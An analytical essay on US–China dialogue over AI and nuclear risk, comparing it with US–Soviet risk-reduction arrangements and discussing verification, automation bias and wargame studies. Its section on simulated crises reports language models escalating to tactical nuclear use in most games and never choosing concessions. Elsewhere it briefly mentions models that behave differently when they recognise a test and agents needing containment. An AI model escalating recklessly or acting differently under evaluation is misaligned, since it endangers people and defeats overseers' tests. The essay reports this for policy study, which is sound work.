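| Woodside, November 2023 | Presidents | AI talks; restored military contacts | No; only Washington mentioned AI risk | Military talks in two months, AI talks in six | Nothing |
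| Geneva, May 2024 | Mid-level officials | Nothing | No | No second round | Unclear; an American election was near |
| Lima, November 2024 | Presidents | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | No follow-up talks | New administration in Washington |
| Maritime meeting, April 2025 | Military officers | No new agreement reported | Unclear | Defence ministers met in October | Nothing, despite new tariffs |
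| Busan, October 2025 | Presidents | Trade truce | No; only China mentioned AI | Summit in Beijing | Nothing |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Presidents | AI talks in principle | No; missing from both main accounts | AI talks in New York in September | A delay of about two months |
| Washington, September 2026 | Presidents and economic officials | AI dialogue and incident channel | Nearly; different names for AI | By early December, no confirmed session | Nothing |
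| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Presidents | Human involvement in major military operations, by Bessent's account | No | Too early to tell | Nothing, despite new chip rules |

### Leaders, offices and grievances

One explanation is that leaders' meetings keep the talks going. The Woodside summit fits this explanation best, because the presidents restored military talks that China had refused to hold for 15 months, and the first took place within two months. The nuclear consultations fit it worst, because Biden and Xi agreed at the same summit to continue them and China never held another. A president's approval can reopen a channel, but officials can still let it lapse, or the president can change his mind.

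Another explanation is that some talks survived because they had permanent offices and schedules. It best fits April 2025, when officers held a maritime meeting under the 1998 agreement ten weeks into a new presidency, despite the new tariffs. It is weakest for August 2022, when China cancelled those maritime meetings and the yearly policy talks.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to work on both trade and AI. They created a standing body for trade, the Board of Trade, but the AI dialogue has none. The board began operating in late September and held two days of farm talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that officials were preparing the next AI session within the trade negotiations and had set it for 27 November, but neither government has publicly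 confirmed that it took place.

The Board of Trade may have kept officials meeting, or the two governments may have created it because they already wanted results on trade. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, said farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. An office for AI would therefore help less than the comparison with trade suggests, though it would at least give someone the job of arranging the next meeting.

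A third view is that talks last only while neither side has a grievance it wants to signal. The cancellations after Pelosi's visit fit this view best, and the 2025 trade war fits it worst because Trump and Xi kept calling each other throughout. Xi also received Trump in Beijing five months after Washington announced $11 billion of arms sales to Taiwan in December 2025. Those sales were worth more than ten times as much as the four packages that preceded China's suspension of nuclear talks in 2024.

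A narrower version of the grievance explanation, in which China breaks off the contacts that Washington wants more than Beijing does, fits the record better. Perry World House's *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* points out that the 2022 measures affected fields that mattered to the Biden administration. By 2025 Beijing wanted the leaders' meetings for its own reasons, including tariff relief, so cancelling them would have hurt China too. This version also explains why the nuclear consultations were so fragile, since the Americans hoped to learn about China's arsenal and China saw little to gain in return.

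### Linkage as a bargaining tool

Suspending talks is easy for Beijing because it requires no ships or sanctions, and China can reverse it when it chooses. China's Defence Ministry called the 2022 measures a "necessary warning", China Daily reported. In 2024, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said the United States must respect China's "core interests" and create the "necessary conditions" for further nuclear talks, according to Liang.

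A government can also use a suspension as a convenient way out of talks that have disappointed it. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, describes an unofficial meeting in Shanghai four months after the nuclear consultations. Hu Side, a former head of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, led the Chinese team. A longtime Chinese participant said afterwards that he had "lost heart" and that the chance to avoid an arms race had gone. Senior Chinese officials received a summary of such views, which Kulacki thinks very likely influenced the suspension. He has no direct evidence, but it would help explain why China had turned down a second meeting before the largest arms packages of 2024.

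Washington argues that the two countries should keep talking about nuclear risk whatever their other disputes. AFP's *US regrets China decision to suspend arms talks* (2024) reported that Matthew Miller, a State Department spokesman, accused China of following Russia, which had suspended New START during the war in Ukraine. The argument is strongest for crisis channels, because a false alarm endangers both countries and they are most likely to misread one when relations are bad.

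China's position does not cover what should happen if an accident occurs while talks are suspended. Chinese officials who refuse calls as a show of anger also miss any warning the caller wanted to give. Nor has Beijing said whether Lin's condition requires an end to arms sales or only a pause, so American officials cannot know what concession would restart the talks.

The American position does not address Beijing's complaint that a reliable line makes it safer for American forces to operate near China. It is also a good argument for protecting a line meant for use after a collision, but a weaker one for protecting a meeting where one side hopes to learn about the other's weapons. China did not make this distinction in 2022, but it came close in the autumn of 2024, when its officers discussed crisis communications while the nuclear consultations stayed suspended.

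American officials also find it hard to defend the channels, because the more often they say a channel matters to them, the more Beijing can expect to gain by closing it.

In 2026 China began to use the leaders' own meetings in the same way. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* cites a February Financial Times report that Beijing had privately warned that a possible $20 billion arms sale could derail Trump's trip to China. In September China told Washington it would cancel Xi's visit if the United States approved new sales first, according to The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). Washington had already paused a record $14 billion package after the Beijing summit, as the Associated Press' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) noted, and Xi came as planned. Trump also linked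 the issues by calling the package a negotiating chip. The table probably understates linkage in 2026, because a successful threat does not result in a cancelled meeting.

### Four US–Soviet arrangements that lasted

Washington and Moscow had serious grievances as well, but several of their arrangements for avoiding accidental war lasted for decades. The oldest, the 1963 hotline, linked the two leaders by cable and radio telegraph, and the governments added satellite circuits in 1971, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. It carried written messages, so neither leader had to respond before consulting advisers.

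The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow on nuclear accidents added rules for when to send a message. The U.S. State Department's text of the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* requires each side to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. Each must also do so if a missile-warning system detects unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with that system or its communications, and either could lead to nuclear war. Either side may also ask for information. The September 2026 texts contain nothing comparable, although an AI agent inside a missile-warning network would cause the kind of interference the 1971 agreement covers.

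The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea dealt with ships and aircraft that harassed each other. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to practical discussions kept out of the political limelight. The two navies agreed to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, share information about incidents through naval attachés, and review the agreement every year, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

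The yearly review was hardest to sustain in 1980, when the United States was the side with a grievance. Soviet forces had invaded Afghanistan, and American officers counted eight violations around one of their ships, the *Harlan County*, in April alone. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, Winkler (2022) recounts how a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked the Pentagon out of it. Cifrino argued that Moscow could treat a postponement as a breach and demand renegotiation, and that the review was the proper place to complain about the violations.

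The Americans went to Moscow but showed their displeasure by declining the lavish outings that usually accompanied the talks. The Soviet officers were annoyed and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan's administration continued the meetings and kept the outings modest. In 1981 the Soviet delegation, which had toured New York two years earlier, visited a home and garden store in Virginia. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that Soviet crews had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records a review in May 2021, four months after Biden took office.

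The risk reduction centres, which the two governments agreed in 1987 to set up, provided permanent staff. An announcement from the Reagan Library (1988) names the American centre's first director and provides for a staff director from the State Department and a deputy from the Pentagon. The centres were to operate 24 hours a day, and their representatives were to meet at least once a year. Treaties gave the staff steady work. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two countries exchanged 1,800 messages in 1988, and the total had reached 15,000 notifications by 1997, though the later figure may include messages exchanged with other countries.

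This routine proved useful on 11 September 2001. The attack on the Pentagon had cut normal military communications with Russia just as American forces were moving to a higher alert. The centre sent Moscow a message saying that the alert was "not directed at Russia", Time reported in 2023. The Russian officers who received it were used to reading messages from that office.

Russia's suspension of New START in 2023 then ended most of the traffic. American officials expected notifications to fall below a tenth of their 2019 level, but Moscow kept its centre staffed. By contrast, the two countries suspended their high-level military dialogue in 2021 and agreed to restore it only in February 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military-to-military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026). These four examples also make the Soviet record look more encouraging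 than it is, because they leave out the treaties that did not survive.

The legal form of the 1971 and 1987 agreements probably helped them survive. They have no end date, so they stay in force if a new president does nothing. New START had a fixed term and expired when the United States and Russia failed to replace it. The AI dialogue is weaker still, because officials have to arrange each session separately and a new president can end it by not scheduling another.

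### Where the comparison with China fails

The United States and China signed a maritime agreement in 1998 that, like the 1972 US–Soviet agreement, provides for yearly meetings. It mainly sets up a way to consult, whereas the Soviet agreement gave officers specific rules whose violation they could discuss. The American and Soviet navies both gained from those rules because they shadowed each other across several oceans. Copying the rules would not remove China's objection to American forces operating so close to its coast.

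The United States and China also have less routine business to conduct than the United States and the Soviet Union did. US-Soviet arms control treaties required thousands of notifications, and staff on both sides learned to trust the line by using it on ordinary days. The United States and China have no such treaty, and their missile-test notices in 2024 were voluntary.

In 2020 the watch officers at the American centre worked in six languages, and Chinese is not on the list in the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. Time reported that the centre was experimenting with machine translation in case it gained more partners, and many experts thought a similar line to Beijing was realistic. The centre also handles notifications about cyber incidents, according to Gamberini (2024) in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. It would therefore be a sensible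 place to run the American end of the AI incident channel, though its staff could report only what AI companies had told them.

### What presidents can do during a handover

Without such offices, US–China talks depend heavily on the presidents, especially when one of them is about to leave. A president can use a leaders' meeting to send an assurance to people who do not yet hold office. Xi used the Lima meeting to send one to Trump's incoming team and to restate his red lines, so the new administration could not later claim not to have known them.

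Presidents can also give officials permission to talk. This matters in Washington as well as in Beijing, because other departments find it harder to block an official who can cite the president. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Bessent announced in November 2026 that work on the AI dialogue had begun on Trump's instructions.

An outgoing president cannot pass that permission on, and a political promise like the one in Lima does not bind his successor. Laws and treaties are more durable, but a president can still withdraw from a treaty, as George W. Bush did from the one that restricted missile defences. A president-elect can describe his plans but cannot order anything until he takes office.

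All the changes of administration in this record took place in the United States. Xi has led China since 2012, so he still holds the office in which he affirmed human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials can therefore remind Xi of a statement he made himself, but the only American statement Chinese officials can cite to Trump was made by Biden.

Unofficial dialogue loses fewer participants than official dialogue when a president leaves. Kulacki writes that the nuclear discussions among scholars and former officials had run for almost twenty years by 2024, and that many participants knew each other well. At the Shanghai meeting, the Chinese side insisted on a 90-minute session for young scholars, despite American objections. Although participants in unofficial talks cannot answer a crisis call, they can explain to a new administration what the last one tried.

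### "As long as you and I are in charge"

Ng reported that Trump told Xi in his opening remarks in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Xi replied that Trump's efforts would "go down in history".

Two leaders who trust each other can overrule cautious officials, and each may hesitate to believe that the other has ordered an attack. Their relationship might make a government think an attack less likely, much as a reassuring call does.

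But if Beijing expects no attack because it trusts Trump, it will think an attack more likely when he leaves, even if no American submarine or missile has moved. The two leaders' goodwill also does not help a duty officer interpret a strange intrusion at night. Officials who expect the leaders to settle everything may wait for them, as Chinese officials did in 2001.

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so a successor would have to ask the people who were there what was agreed. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the Republican losses in the midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China, and that officials on both sides now needed to put the leaders' understandings into practice.

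The Chinese Communist Party will choose a new leadership at its next congress in 2027, including the body that commands the armed forces. Xi may well stay, since the party sets no limit on his terms as leader, but the people around him could change. Wang Yi and He Lifeng, who manage the diplomatic and economic channels to Washington, will both be over 70, past the age at which senior officials usually retire. If both go, the Americans will lose their main contacts even if Xi stays.

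A harder test comes in January 2029, when Trump's second and last term ends. If the incident channel has a staffed office and a yearly meeting by then, the next president can keep it without having to decide anything. If it still depends on Bessent and He, it will probably lapse until their successors have met. The fears of 2020 could also return in the weeks between the election and the inauguration.

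## What the promises cannot guarantee

Even if the incident channel gets a permanent office before 2029, neither government will be able to check the other's promises about AI and weapons. In Lima the presidents affirmed human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent says that in Shenzhen they agreed on human involvement in major military operations. These promises could protect less than they seem to even if both sides keep them, because the person who makes the final decision may simply follow a machine's advice.

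### Counting missiles and inspecting software

Inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large, take a long time to build and cannot be copied like software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent.

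Suppose a Chinese inspector visits an American command centre and sees a program that sends no launch order without an officer's approval. Technicians might have installed that version for the visit. After the inspector left, they could change "wait for approval" to "proceed unless stopped" within minutes, and satellites would not detect the change. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, can prove that two copies of a program are identical, but not that the approved copy is the one running on the real machines.

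A modern AI model consists largely of numbers that its developer sets through training, so even an inspector with the complete file could not tell from reading it how the model would respond to a real attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* says that methods for working out what these numbers do are not mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

Human control of a nuclear decision depends in large part on conditions outside the software: how many minutes the leader has, whether other evidence is available, and whether officers have orders to follow the machine's recommendation.

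Neither state would let inspectors examine its nuclear warning and command systems, because an inspection would reveal how to defeat them. Someone who knew which radar and satellite data trigger an alarm could fake an attack or hide a real one, and someone who knew how launch orders travel could plan to block them. China has a further reason to refuse, since it protects its nuclear forces largely by hiding them.

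Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. He concludes that, with enough preparation, checking an AI treaty need be no harder than the tasks that nuclear arms control has already managed. But he is mainly considering AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could examine. A program that assesses missile warnings could run on much less hardware, inside buildings that no foreigner may enter. One of his recommendations that still applies to such a program is to start with an incomplete system of checks, designed so that governments could close the gaps quickly once they wanted to.

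Without inspections, each side would have to rely on the other's fear of retaliation. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that no outside authority enforces arms control, so states generally depend on reciprocity. But a state can respond to a violation only if it notices it. The paper also notes that agreements work better when they draw clear lines, and the Lima sentence does not draw one because the presidents did not define human control.

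### Partial measures

Scholars and officials have suggested or tried several steps that need no access to secret systems. Britain, France and the United States made unilateral statements in 2022, participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue compared definitions, and Xiao Qian has recommended joint exercises. The United States or China could also publish more of its doctrine on AI in nuclear command.

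| Measure | What the other side could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | At which steps a human must act, and who that person is | Whether officers follow it in a crisis |
| Exchanged definitions | Whether both governments mean the same thing by "human control" | Whether either government has it |
| Joint exercises | How officials react to an invented false alarm, and whether the contact lines work | How the real systems are set up |
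| Unilateral statements | What a government is willing to have quoted back to it | Whether it will drop the policy later |

Each side would probably learn the most from an exercise, because it could watch whether the other's officials asked for independent evidence before acting on a computer's warning. But serving officers would behave more carefully than usual in front of a rival. Doctrine has a different advantage because a government's own officers read it. If a published rule required people to check an AI warning against a separate source, an officer could cite the rule when refusing to skip that step.

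Physical arrangements can be better evidence than promises. China's practice of storing warheads apart from their launchers gives its leaders time to think, and foreign satellites may detect some of the preparations for firing. If China moved towards launching on warning, that evidence would weaken and other governments would have to rely more on Xi's word.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's advice more readily than its reliability justifies. Its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Both have contributed to deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian civilian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems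 of American Patriot missiles helped cause two accidents that killed three people.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to AI systems. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these, participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

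Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with a moderate background in AI would change their answer after AI advice 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. But the participants were members of the public, with no training in military decisions.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see the right answer for themselves.

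| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimate for trials in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were thus less than half as likely as the civilians to follow the machine's incorrect advice. Their training may be the reason, although Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The two groups failed to follow correct advice about equally often, but that measure is rough because it can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer.

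These results are encouraging for ordinary military work, where an officer can look at the picture and disagree, but they are less informative about a nuclear alarm. A president with eight minutes and a single assessment would be in a position closer to the harder rounds, which the researchers left out of this analysis because participants could not check the advice. The experiment also did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning. The participants were students answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, not commanders who feared an attack.

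Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training". The researchers take this as a sign of well-judged trust, but the finding is less reassuring than they suggest. They assigned the description at random, regardless of whether the advice was correct, so the cadets were responding to a label. A president whose staff say that the warning software did well in tests has the same kind of assurance as the cadets, and no test can include a real nuclear attack.

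A very accurate warning system may even make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Officers who have seen a system work correctly for twenty years will find it hard to doubt when it fails.

### Language models in simulated crises

Neither government is known to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to advise its leader on nuclear weapons. But these models are entering defence work and could shape the assessments and options a leader sees, even though the leader would still make the decision.

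In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had AI models run invented countries in wargames. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases as far as nuclear use. That year Lamparth and colleagues compared models with American national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with changes to the scenario. Two larger studies from 2026 use newer models, but neither compares them with human players.

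In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

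At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because a simulated accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

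GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Still, a missile warning imposes a deadline, and a model that seems restrained in tests without one may give less restrained advice when time is short.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight American and Chinese models for advice instead of running a game. They used 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about crises in which a country must choose among five responses. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers.

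In the crises, ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% of its answers and GLM in 23%. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's country does not explain the difference. Every model chose actual nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers. The country receiving the advice mattered more than the wording. The average share of nuclear options was 31% for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten nuclear use earlier than others.

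The language a model reasons in may also affect its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests this and, according to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, finds that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. If other languages also make a difference, American and Chinese officers could get different advice from the same model.

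The two sets of figures count different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Payne counts a game if it includes even one nuclear strike, and most of the games last many turns. Jensen and colleagues count each answer to a separate question. Payne's models were also competing against an opponent, whereas the models in the Jensen study had to make one recommendation per question.

Inconsistency may be the greater danger for a leader who relies on such advice. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked once would see one confident recommendation, without knowing that a second attempt might have produced the opposite. Staff could guard against this by running the question many times and showing the leader how far the answers differ.

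No simulation of this kind can show whether a leader would take the advice. The models face no real consequences, and a government's system would have its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues had no expert answers for comparison, so their results do not show that people would have done better. The results also apply only to the versions tested, which developers have since replaced.

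### The American case against talks

Critics in Washington suspect that Beijing mainly wants relief from American export controls. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in May 2026 that fear of falling further behind the United States drives China's AI policy more than fear of dangerous models in the hands of criminals, according to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026). The Carnegie Endowment wants Washington to reject any "chips for safety" deal, which would mean easing its controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Such a deal would be lopsided, since the United States could not take back the chips or easily check the commitments.

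The usual reply is to keep export controls out of the talks. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, would also exclude open-source models and access to American models, and would have technical experts lead the discussions. The American side likewise kept export controls off the AI agenda in September. This answers the fear of a bad bargain, because Beijing cannot use the AI talks to win concessions that American negotiators there are not allowed to offer.

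Export controls are still an obstacle, as they were in Geneva, because they discourage Chinese officials from describing their models' weaknesses. The dispute has also spread from chips to the models themselves. MacCarthy writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) that American authorities now use export controls to decide which models developers may release to everyone and which only to approved users. China is moving towards a similar system.

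In The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026), the journalist Sebastian Mallaby argues that the chip controls have failed. If he is right, Washington would lose little by trading them away, but Beijing should also offer little in return. China's protests against the November rules suggest that it still finds the controls harmful.

Another objection is that talks would reveal American weaknesses. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor's *Debatable* that China might not be "a trustworthy partner" and that talks would probably involve "intellectual property theft".

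However, the former officials whom Chow reported on expect Washington to learn about Chinese weaknesses too. Companies can also refuse access. Semafor reports that Anthropic declined to give a Chinese think tank its Mythos model. Whether the United States benefits from sharing knowledge depends largely on the subject, and it would not benefit from helping Chinese laboratories find new ways to attack networks. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by China Daily, suggests discussing how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build closed environments that really contain them. The United States would benefit if Chinese laboratories became better at this, because a contained agent cannot break into an American hospital.

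The third worry is false confidence. An American planner who believed that China would never automate a launch might stop looking for signs that it had. But a government that was secretly automating its launch system would willingly promise not to, so intelligence agencies should treat the Lima sentence as very weak evidence of what China has built. Neither government has publicly relaxed its nuclear planning because of it. Politicians and the public are easier to mislead, especially when headlines report that China has rejected AI-powered nuclear weapons. The critics are right that people may oversell such promises, but governments can address this by describing them accurately and need not stop making them.

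Finally, critics say that the leading side loses by accepting limits. This is a serious objection to a common cap on how powerful models may become, since the leading side would have more to give up. But the September agreement sets no limits, and MacCarthy and Schonander want exchanges without binding commitments. A rule that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons constrains the leading side only if it wants to automate that decision.

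The argument is stronger for conventional war. If American software could select targets faster than China's, requiring a person to approve each target would cancel part of that advantage. This may be one reason Bessent's account of Shenzhen leaves so much room for interpretation.

The American lead in AI is also shrinking. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy argues that this makes talks more urgent, because each side then needs to know which uses of AI would cross the other's red lines.

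### Chinese doubts

Many in Beijing have similar suspicions about Washington. MacCarthy reports that China's leaders fear the United States could use its most capable models to attack Chinese networks. Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that allow American surveillance. Scholars such as Cai Cuihong and Cui Fan have also questioned American motives.

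MacCarthy is American, and Chinese institutions often sound more hopeful in public. In a commentary on the Beijing summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". But public optimism from a Chinese state university is weak evidence of what officials think in private, particularly about a meeting that Xi hosted.

China's doubts also point to a weakness in the American argument about limits, because whether a limit hurts the leader depends on how negotiators write it. Freezing both countries' models at their present level would preserve the American lead, which is what many in China fear, while holding back only the most advanced models would let China catch up, which is what Trump fears.

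### How much the relationship can bear

McGuire has since said that the September results may already be close to the most the current relationship can allow, according to VOA. He thinks China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. The two governments have not jointly published anything on AI since then that goes further.

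He still sees some use in dialogue. It could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and serve as a confidence-building measure, a step that makes a rival's intentions easier to judge without limiting its forces. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University likewise told VOA that the realistic short-term goal is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sheehan hopes for "something short of cooperation" that is still better than unrestrained competition.

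McGuire's position is consistent, because sceptics who want to keep every export control can still support an exchange about accidents. Its weakness is that it depends on Beijing's willingness to keep talking. His May 2026 article recommended "maximum pressure" on China alongside targeted talks, and Beijing has often responded to pressure by ending talks.

### Taiwan, the arms race and third parties

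Dialogue can correct misunderstandings, but a Chinese leader could decide to invade Taiwan, and an American president to defend it, even if they understood each other perfectly. Geopolitechs' *Graham Allison at Davos* reports on a panel with the Harvard political scientist and recommends quiet channels below the leaders to reduce miscalculation. According to its title, Trump and Xi may "lock in more binding understandings on Taiwan". Such understandings could make a deliberate war less likely, but officials in an AI dialogue have no authority to negotiate them.

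Contact would matter again once fighting had started. Washington might, for instance, have to explain that an attack on a dual-use satellite did not mean a nuclear attack was coming, but Beijing would have much less reason to believe Washington than in peacetime.

The competition for faster weapons also continues. The United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI that shortens the time between finding a target and attacking it, according to Kahn and colleagues. They write that 20 people in the American army's 18th Airborne Corps, using one such system called Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. In the recent war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. No US–China text includes a call for either side to slow down. As attacks become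 faster, leaders have less time to question an alarm, so human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons can weaken without either government breaking its promise.

A bargain between the US and China does not bind other states or private groups. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea, which are not parties to the US–China talks, have not. Criminals and terrorists can use AI models that anyone can download. MacCarthy says China is starting to require its most capable models to stay closed, but American companies already use Chinese open models widely, and neither government can recall downloaded copies.
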